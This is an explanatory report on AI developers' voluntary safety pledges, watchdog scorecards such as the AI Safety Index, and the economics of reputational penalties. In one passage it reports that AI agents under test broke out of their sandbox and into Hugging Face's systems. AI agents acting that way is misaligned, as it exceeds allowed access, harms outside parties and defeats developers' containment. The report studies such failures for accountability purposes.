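# What happens to AI developers that are seen to neglect their safety commitments

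## What have AI developers promised, and what counts as neglecting a promise?

A safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will test, secure, disclose or restrain its systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many such promises since 2023. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Most of the promises are called voluntary commitments because no law required them. Journalists, watchdog groups and former employees have accused several of the companies of breaking, delaying or weakening their commitments. The consequences of an accusation depend a good deal on exactly what the company promised and who can act on the accusation.

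### The White House and Seoul commitments

The first large set of promises came in July 2023, when the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The full list is in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The signatories undertake to:

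1. have their own staff and outsiders attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that users can recognise them;
6. publish reports on what major new models can and cannot do;
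7. give priority to research on social harms such as discrimination;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Officials presented the pledges as a stopgap. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action", and the companies meant them to last until regulation on the same subjects took over. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes, nobody undid the companies' commitments. They are presumably still in force, though it can be hard to tell. In early 2025 Anthropic deleted several of them from its website, apparently without notice. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, spotted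 the change, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour them, as People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported.

The second set dates from 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at the start, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, and four more joined later. The commitments went further than the White House list in one respect. Each company undertook to set thresholds in advance at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The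 companies set those thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which also lets a company withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the pledge but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. In ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute called tests of models "meaningless" unless somebody has the power to block a dangerous release.

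### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for models in use and some kind of internal or external oversight. Nine include conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight include conditions for halting its development.

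OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fair example of how these commitments work. OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In each area, the company tests new models against two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High in biology, for instance, could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the higher threshold, the company must also have safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has worked out what they should be. An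 internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders learn mainly from this report whether the company ran the tests that its framework calls for, so a missing card is a more serious gap than it may sound. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that other developers had published such reports months after release or not at all.

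### Which promises can a company clearly break?

Every Seoul signatory promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which took place in February 2025. Because the promise specified a document, its subject and a deadline, anyone could check online after the deadline whether a company had kept it.

In the seventh White House commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A company that halved its team could reply that the remaining half has more authority than the whole team had before. The wording doesn't settle whether that counts, because it doesn't specify how much budget or staff a team needs, or whether it needs veto power. When Wang and colleagues set out to grade the signatories, the commitments gave them no criteria for deciding whether a company had done what it promised, so they split the text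 into 30 yes-or-no questions and devised their own tests for answering them.

Most promises fall between these two. The White House commitment to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope" is limited by how it defines that scope. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than anything the industry had already released, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither version covered a smaller or cheaper model, even if millions of people used it. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently" minimise risk is weak because OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Outsiders may therefore be unable to show that the company broke the promise, and the company may have no easy way to prove that it kept it.

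It is also debatable whether IBM and Samsung met the Seoul deadline for a framework "focused on severe risks". IBM responded with a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung with a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

### Five things that critics call neglect

The plainest case of neglect is a company not doing what it promised. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six Seoul signatories that had not published a framework. Four (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had signed on the first day. The other two, 01.AI and Minimax, joined later and so had less time, but by December that was only a weak excuse.

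A developer that promises a safety framework can still deliver it two months late, but a promise of testing before release is broken once a model launches without it. At an earlier summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. Whether those three broke their promise or were only slow to keep it depends on what they released in the meantime.

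It is harder to catch a company that rewords a promise without drawing attention to the change. OpenAI published a revised framework openly in April 2025, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" with this change, though he said he was happy overall to see the update, which nobody had strictly required. The new version has a change log at the back, but the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on it because it was incomplete.

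It is normal for developers to revise their safety policies. The November 2026 copy of METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. The Seoul commitments allow revisions if the company makes them public and explains its reasons. So it seems that a signatory that drops a safeguard from its framework without explanation may be breaking the Seoul pledge, even if it had good reasons.

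In an open withdrawal, by contrast, the company announces that it will no longer keep its promise. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it gave up its pledge to pause the training of models it could not make safe and described its new plans as "public goals" instead of "hard commitments". A developer can also include an exception in the promise itself. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirms that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. Critics could hardly say that OpenAI broke its promise if it used that clause as written, though they could call the promise weak.

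The remaining case is an accident that shows a safeguard was not what the company said it was. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had written about this kind of danger in its 2025 framework, which said that a model with strong hacking skills might get past the sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it. The company had also promised that any large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability would have safeguards against misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

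But an accident alone does not show that a company neglected a promise. A company can install every safeguard it promised and still have one fail, and people can disagree about whether a test run counts as "large-scale internal deployment". To show neglect, a critic needs evidence of what the company had in place before the accident, and usually only the company has that evidence.

### Who imposes the consequences, and what "voluntary" leaves open

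A reputational penalty is the loss a firm suffers because others trust it less. Journalists, watchdog groups and rivals can set it off, but customers, employees and the public impose it, and none of them has to meet a standard of proof. Regulatory consequences come from public authorities such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, or a state attorney general, a US state's chief legal officer. These bodies can open investigations, demand documents and seek penalties, within the powers the legislature gave them. Judicial consequences, chiefly damages and court orders, come from judges, and only after someone with the right to sue has done so. Financial consequences come from investors, lenders and business customers who pay less, ask for better terms or go elsewhere. A fine also costs money, but a regulator has to justify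 it under a rule, whereas investors need no such justification to sell.

A promise is voluntary if no law required the company to make it, but breaking it may still have legal consequences, in addition to any effects on reputation and money. Wang and colleagues list the absence of penalties for noncompliance among the main weaknesses of voluntary measures, and the White House commitments came with no sanctions and no monitoring. Other law may still apply, however. US consumer law defines a deceptive practice as a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and that definition includes claims a company made voluntarily.

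Lawmakers have also begun to build on what the companies wrote. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign to show how they will meet the EU's AI Act, commits them to define measurable tiers of risk. OpenAI now publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices line up with the California act and the EU code, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company web pages. A safety framework that such a company first wrote voluntarily is now at least partly a compliance document.

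A legal duty to follow one's own framework is only as strict as the framework's wording. The five leading developers published fuller frameworks as the US and EU compliance deadlines approached, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that these had "weak teeth": some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A developer that commits to a number takes on more legal risk than one that promises to do what is sufficient.

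## How well do developers keep their promises, and who checks?

The White House commitments came with no official monitoring, so academics, nonprofits and journalists check whether companies keep them, relying mostly on what the companies publish about themselves. A company that gets a low score from these groups may have neglected a promise, or may only have failed to disclose its work.

### Scoring the White House commitments

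In the most thorough check so far, Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point on a question only if its own published documents showed that it had met the relevant part of the commitments. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. The researchers argue that this rule is fair because it gives each company control over its own score.

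The researchers collected blog posts, model cards, technical reports and policies, and used a script to query Perplexity, an AI search service, for anything they had missed. Two of them separately scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They call this substantial agreement, although two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. They blame the disagreements mainly on the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in company documents.

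OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic followed with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 53% in the full paper and 52% in the published abstract.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so the first group's two-month head start probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers suspect that the first signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may mean only that a company promised to do what it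 was already doing.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, though many earned those points automatically because they made no such models. Every company described what its model could do, which also helps to sell it. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered a trust and safety team, and no company had a lasting programme to help citizens understand AI.

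All of this describes conduct up to the end of 2024, so the scores don't reflect the framework revisions of 2025 and 2026, including Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause training.

### How one score arises

The third White House commitment includes "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To pass this item, a company had to show that it restricts access to the weights themselves, not just to data or code.

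OpenAI passed because it had described an internal service, AccessManager, that controls who can reach sensitive resources, and had listed model weights among them. Anthropic failed because its Responsible Scaling Policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that these tools restricted access to the weights. Amazon failed because the researchers found nothing relevant. Palantir passed by default because, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, it was not a frontier developer, so they gave it full marks for the whole commitment.

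Anthropic probably does limit which employees can handle its weights. On the two neighbouring questions, the researchers gave it credit for other security measures around the weights and for an insider-threat detection programme, which no other company had documented. The zero probably reflects a sentence missing from a policy document, but including that sentence would have tied Anthropic with OpenAI, which finished exactly one point ahead overall.

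Palantir's default pass also explains why the paper's abstract gives the average for weight security as 17% while the results table gives 23%. The table's average drops to 17% if Palantir's 100% is replaced with a zero. The study's most quoted finding therefore changes by six percentage points depending on how one company is scored, and that company may have had no frontier model to protect.

### The AI Safety Index

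The fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026, graded nine companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year with the aim of "creating reputational pressure", according to its two-page summary. On the usual schedule, the next edition would be due around the end of the year.

The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas:

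- risk assessment;
- current harms;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities;
- governance and accountability;
- information sharing.

The evidence includes company documents, results on public safety benchmarks and answers to a survey that the institute sends to each company. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute also uses press reports, which can reveal practices that a company would rather not publish.

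Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the areas they know. They are Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Sharon Li of Wisconsin-Madison, Robert Trager of Oxford, Yi Zeng of Renmin University, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each grader decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades within each area, then averages the six areas to get an overall score from 0 (an F) to 4 (an A).

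The table sets the July 2026 results beside the scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from a year earlier.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, July 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | C | D |
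| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | not graded | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The graders wrote that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Russell accused companies of planning to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

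Yet all four companies scored higher in July 2026 than a year before. Only one of the 37 indicators, on the Seoul commitments, directly measures whether a company has kept to voluntary pledges. The rest mostly concern what it does and publishes now. A company can therefore abandon a promise and offset the lost marks with better testing or fuller documents. The indicators and the panel have also changed somewhat between editions, so Anthropic's gain of 0.02 means very little. OpenAI's record looks worse when measured from December 2025, when it had a C+.

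xAI's fall is too large to dismiss in this way. Its score roughly halved in a year, and in 2026 it failed to return the survey for the first time. The graders saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the July grades take no account of the Hugging Face incident.

### Other scorekeepers

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates companies' safety frameworks. It looks at how a company says it will identify, measure, reduce and assign responsibility for risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The ratings are useful for comparing promises, but a company with an excellent framework may still not follow it.

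AI Lab Watch has a wider scope. Its creator, Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks, and he runs a companion site, AI Safety Claims. As of July 2026, he had not updated either site since September 2025. Companies revise their frameworks several times a year, so both sites are now useful mainly as a record of 2025.

The Midas Project, which caught Anthropic deleting commitments from its website in early 2025, has since accused OpenAI of breaking state law. Deletions are hard to dispute because two dated copies of a web page can show that a promise was removed. Comparing web pages can't show, however, whether a security team is underfunded.

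A year after the first White House pledges, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and publishing reports. Wang and colleagues say their own results largely agree with hers.

These projects are not fully independent of one another. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, although its own panel does the grading. It also took part of its record of safety research from AI Lab Watch, and had to add the work published since Stein-Perlman's last update. If SaferAI and the institute both mark down the same framework, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations.

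### What do the scores measure?

Only the sixth White House commitment, on public reporting, requires a company to publish anything about its conduct. A company could in principle keep the other seven, publish nothing and score zero on all of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that full openness about how a company protects its weights could make them easier to steal. A company may also lack permission to reveal what it has shared with a government or a rival.

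The need for secrecy justifies withholding some kinds of information more than others. On each of the three questions about weight security, at least one company had published enough to pass, so some disclosure must be possible. Companies have no security reason to hide a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws and cannot work unless they know about it. Eight companies scored zero on the bug bounty commitment, and their silence is much stronger evidence of neglect than Anthropic's omission of a sentence about access to weights.

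Scores based on company documents can also be too generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child abuse. The researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but their rule was to reward constructive steps regardless of contradictory behaviour elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify individual claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful, and a company that exaggerates could outrank one that is careful and says little.

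The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. In a December 2025 release, it attributed the gap between the leading companies and the stragglers partly to "limited disclosure" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that business customers should not treat the grades as a safety certificate for any particular model.

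The choice of weights also affects the scores. Wang and colleagues give every question one point, so the commitment on public reporting, which has seven questions, counts more than three times as much as the one on outside reports of flaws, which has two. The paper also contains the figures for averaging the eight commitments equally. With that method, the overall average falls from 53% to 49%, and Microsoft overtakes Google, by 74% to 72%. OpenAI stays first and Apple last. The top and bottom of the ranking therefore seem solid, but small differences in the middle depend on the weights.

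In the AI Safety Index, by contrast, each grader applies private weights, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether a company got a C because every grader gave it a C or because half gave it a B and half a D.

The graders' own views may also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Two of the indicators could reflect those views. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. The other records whether a company has endorsed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a company could oppose such a ban and still test its models with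 great care.

Still, the panel's leanings probably don't explain the order at the top. Wang and colleagues used a different method and older evidence, and they also placed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta. But both assessments depend on what companies disclose, so the leading companies may simply be better at documenting their work.

### The companies' replies

Mistral, which came last in its first appearance in the index, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly. It argued that businesses using such models can build in the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, replied that his staff had contacted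 Mistral "many, many times" and that it never answered the survey.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. A developer that gives away its weights can do little to stop users from removing safeguards through further training, and the index grades companies on this. But a developer of open models can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral promised in Seoul and had not done by December 2025. Z.ai also releases open models, and it scored 0.88, compared with Mistral's 0.33.

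Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer the survey either. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did. Tegmark told Axios that this "shows that they care", since companies had at first shown little interest in taking part. He may be right, but a company that wants a better grade has reason to respond even if it doesn't care.

Eight companies had published their own accounts of how they were complying with the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues rejected some of the claims. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material on what its models can and cannot do. The researchers counted this as public reporting and gave credit for sharing only if a company passed on something it had not made public. Meta's reading has some basis, because the commitment refers to "information sharing among companies and governments" and both can read what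 Meta publishes, but it would let one document satisfy both commitments. Salesforce got no point for the bug bounty it cited because the terms did not specify that they covered its AI systems.

The researchers preferred Anthropic's approach, a web page that listed each of the company's commitments beside what it had done to meet it. They recommend that future pledges require something similar, such as a public progress report after six months. Outsiders would still have to trust the contents, but a company that had done nothing would have to leave an entry blank or write something false.

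## How does a bad safety reputation turn into a cost?

A low grade from the Future of Life Institute leaves a company worse off only if several other things happen. Someone has to notice that the developer neglected a promise, and others have to believe it. The accusation then has to reach people with power over the company, such as customers, investors or prosecutors, and those people have to act on it. Finally, the company has to lose more than it saved by neglecting the promise.

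### Where the chain can break

Nearly every step failed for decades at the American chemical company DuPont. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, reconstructed the company's reasoning from thousands of internal documents that came out in litigation. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon, into the air, ground and drinking water of nearby communities. In 1984 its executives learned that the chemical had reached local water supplies. They met to decide whether to stop using it, keep using it but pay to limit the pollution, or keep using it and do nothing about the pollution. They chose the last option and doubled production.

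Few people outside DuPont could have noticed, because the company held most of the evidence. US chemicals law relied on manufacturers to report damaging information about their own products, which gave them a reason to hide what they knew and avoid learning more. Outsiders who check on AI developers have a similar problem.

Databases of AI incidents fill part of the gap, but they draw heavily on the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines three of them and counts 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 come from an OECD monitor that groups news reports. The databases can therefore miss incidents that don't make the news. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a search of financial regulators' websites that found 20 trading errors by AI-driven systems, none of which appeared in the four incident databases the researchers then checked.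 Databases can also miss a skipped safety test, because it may not lead to an incident.

Employees are better placed than outsiders to notice neglected safety commitments. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, found that access to inside information raised a person's chance of detecting a fraud by 15 percentage points. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they gave more weight to larger cases, which they took to mean that outsiders will investigate when enough money is at stake. The result for larger cases probably does not carry over to AI, because a large fraud leaves traces in accounts and payments, while a test that nobody ran may leave none outside the company.

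People who hear an accusation may also not believe it. DuPont manufactured doubt about the effects of its chemicals and limited how far damaging findings spread. Who reports the story also matters. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026) studied share prices after 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct, and found losses in market value of up to $89.78 million. Investors reacted more strongly when influential media carried the news, particularly if the incident was severe. A watchdog's blog post about a missing system card probably does less damage than the same story in a national newspaper.

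People may direct even a credible accusation at the wrong company. AI law distinguishes the provider of a system from its deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. If a bank's chatbot gives customers disastrous advice, they will complain to the bank, and many of them won't know which developer trained the model.

Even when damaging information comes out, people with the power to act on it may decide not to. When regulators learned such information about PFOA, DuPont could soften enforcement by hiring former officials. It is harder to say how often AI incidents go unanswered. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examines 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports for patterns in how developers, victims, lawmakers and others responded. But it focuses on incidents with a public response recorded in the database, so it is more useful for learning how people respond than how often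 they do.

Regulators can catch and fine a company and still leave it better off for having broken the law. *Profiting from Pollution* covers every civil case under the US Clean Air Act against stationary sources of pollution, such as factories and power plants. In 36% of the cases, breaking the law was profitable even after the company had paid its fine, and this was true of almost every large violation. The fines would have had to be four times as large to remove the gain.

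### The deterrence condition

The economics of this can be put in one line. On purely financial grounds, a pledge is worth keeping when

p × L > G

Here p is the chance that someone catches the company and is believed, L is the loss that results, and G is what the company gains from neglect.

In a hypothetical example, releasing a model a month early is worth $1.2 billion to a developer, but doing so means skipping tests it has promised to run. Skipping them carries a probability p of a loss L. If p is 0.3, L must exceed $4 billion ($1.2 billion divided by 0.3) for the developer to be better off running the tests. If p is 0.1, L must exceed $12 billion.

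L is the average loss across everything that could happen once people believe the accusation, including the case where nothing happens. If there is only a 50% chance that customers, investors or the authorities act, the loss when they do must exceed $8 billion.

The condition also assumes that nobody accuses a company that keeps its promises of breaking them. This is optimistic, because the Future of Life Institute often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Suppose the developer in the example runs every test and still has a 0.1 chance of facing the same accusation and loss. Skipping the tests then raises that chance by only 0.2, so L must exceed $6 billion for the condition to hold.

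Delay weakens deterrence further. DuPont began to pay significant sanctions only 33 years after the 1984 meeting. Shapira and Zingales calculate that $1 billion paid in 2017 was equivalent to $100 million in 1984, a discount of about 7% a year. Even if the executives had correctly foreseen a billion-dollar sanction, they could still have found it worthwhile to pollute without abatement if they thought the chance of detection and punishment was below 19%. These figures imply that DuPont saved only about $19 million in 1984 money by doing nothing. If it had faced the billion-dollar sanction immediately, a 2% chance of having to pay would have justified the abatement.

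Nobody knows how likely the executives thought it was that DuPont would be held to account. Shapira and Zingales doubt they put the odds above 19%, because it took several unlikely events for that to happen. The executives also had little to fear for themselves. By the time the story came out, those involved in the 1980s had died or retired, or were not mentioned in the coverage. AI develops much faster, so the people who decide to skip a test are more likely to still be in their jobs when the consequences arrive.

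Raising the penalty, L, may lower p. Shapira and Zingales warn that harsher sanctions may give companies more reason to suppress information. If lawmakers double L and companies respond by hiding enough to halve p, the law deters no better than before. They therefore have more confidence in measures that bring information out, including rewards for insiders who expose polluters. US law already entitles people who expose certain frauds to between 15% and 30% of the money the government recovers.

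The condition shows only what is profitable for the company. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) cites the economist Gary Becker's stricter standard, which requires the expected legal and reputational penalties together to equal the full harm the offence does to society. This standard has a practical advantage for AI, because a penalty based on harm doesn't have to change each time G jumps, which can happen whenever a rival is about to release a model. But it requires an estimate of the harm, and nobody has a reliable one for a small added risk of catastrophe.

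### How much do companies lose?

Most estimates of L come from event studies. Researchers measure how a company's share price moves when bad news appears, and subtract the movement they would have expected given how the market as a whole moved. They convert the remainder, called the abnormal return, into a loss of market value, then subtract fines, damages and other legal costs. They treat what is left as the reputational penalty, which they attribute to investors expecting the company to lose sales or get worse terms from the people it deals with.

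*The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993) studied 132 cases of alleged and actual corporate fraud from 1978 to 1987. Companies accused of defrauding private parties lost an average of $60.8 million in share value. According to a University of Washington account of the research, legal costs of every kind made up only 5.5% of this loss, or about $3.3 million. The rest was due to lost future sales or higher costs.

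Karpoff later used the energy company Enron to explain how the penalty works. He said Enron made $880 million in 2000 after restating its profits, and that even if half of that was bogus, it still had a profitable core. But buyers and sellers of electricity no longer trusted it to honour its deals, so the profitable part of the business failed too.

Later research on false accounts found the same pattern. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* covers 585 companies that misreported their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million, and losses from damaged reputation were more than 7.5 times as large. Some of the fall in these companies' value corrected prices that the false accounts had inflated, but lost reputation, counted separately, explained two-thirds of the fall.

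Pollution produced a very different result. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% after a first report of allegations and 1.58% after formal charges. These figures come from a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, published under the same title.

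The researchers found the legal penalties for 148 of the cases. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average compliance or clean-up cost was $93.6 million. Legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while the average share loss was only 0.62%, so none of the loss could be attributed to reputation. When the researchers excluded cases that first made the news at settlement, reputation accounted for about 20.5% of the loss, but they could not statistically distinguish this from zero.

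The 1999 paper offers an explanation based on who is harmed. A company that defrauds its customers loses their repeat business. If an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, the fishermen harmed downstream can't stop buying its products, because they never bought any. The company's customers could stop, but the dumping doesn't affect the quality of the plating.

The violations in the 2005 study all predate social media and mainstream sustainable investing, which might have made outsiders' anger cost companies more. But *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with more recent data and found that share prices fell by less than in the 2005 study, and that the reputational penalty was still insignificant on average.

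Legal penalties for pollution were also hard to predict. In the 1999 paper's 283 cases, the average fine or damage award was $9.43 million, but the median was $600,000. The amounts weren't reliably related to the size of the company or the type of violation, so past cases would have been little help to an executive trying to estimate L.

These estimates may all miss part of the loss, because they measure the fall in the share price around one announcement. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* points out that news of misconduct often emerges over several years, from press speculation to an investigation, a verdict and then private lawsuits. This makes the exact size of the reputational penalty uncertain, but probably doesn't explain why the penalty is so much larger for fraud than for pollution.

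### Are AI safety failures more like fraud or pollution?

The dangers that safety frameworks cover look more like pollution, because the victims of a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help may not be the developer's customers. A business that uses the same chatbot to write software has as little reason to leave as the electroplating company's customers did. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters companies when the harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, and fails to when it is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. A slightly higher chance that some future model contributes to a catastrophe fits the second description well.

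If AI is like pollution in this respect, most of L has to come from the law. But most of the pledges are voluntary, and the state laws that now bind developers cap the penalties.

One argument for treating safety failures like fraud is that a developer that claims to have run tests it never ran has misled everyone who relied on the claim, including customers and investors. Buyers cannot easily inspect a model for hidden dangers, so they depend on the developer's word more than buyers of metal parts depend on the manufacturer's. The 1999 paper reports a similar argument that evidence of a polluter falsifying documents might make customers doubt the safety or quality of its products. Similarly, a business may reasonably wonder whether an AI agent that broke out of a test environment would stay within the limits set on the business's network.

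Each comparison fits some failures. A customer who loses data to a misbehaving agent is much like a defrauded buyer. If a developer skips a test for biological risks, its customers lose nothing they can see, and they get the new model sooner. The pollution studies therefore seem the better guide to most pledges about catastrophic risk, unless the developer also lied about what it had done. If that is right, a company that openly drops a pledge should lose less than one that breaks it in secret.

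### Share prices after AI incidents

There are few event studies of AI incidents, and their results vary widely. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports the largest loss, an average abnormal loss of 21.04% in the short term. It covers only five US companies, so one that was already in serious trouble could account for much of that average. The five also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker operating cash flow than companies without AI incidents. The incidents may have caused this, or struggling companies may be more prone to them.

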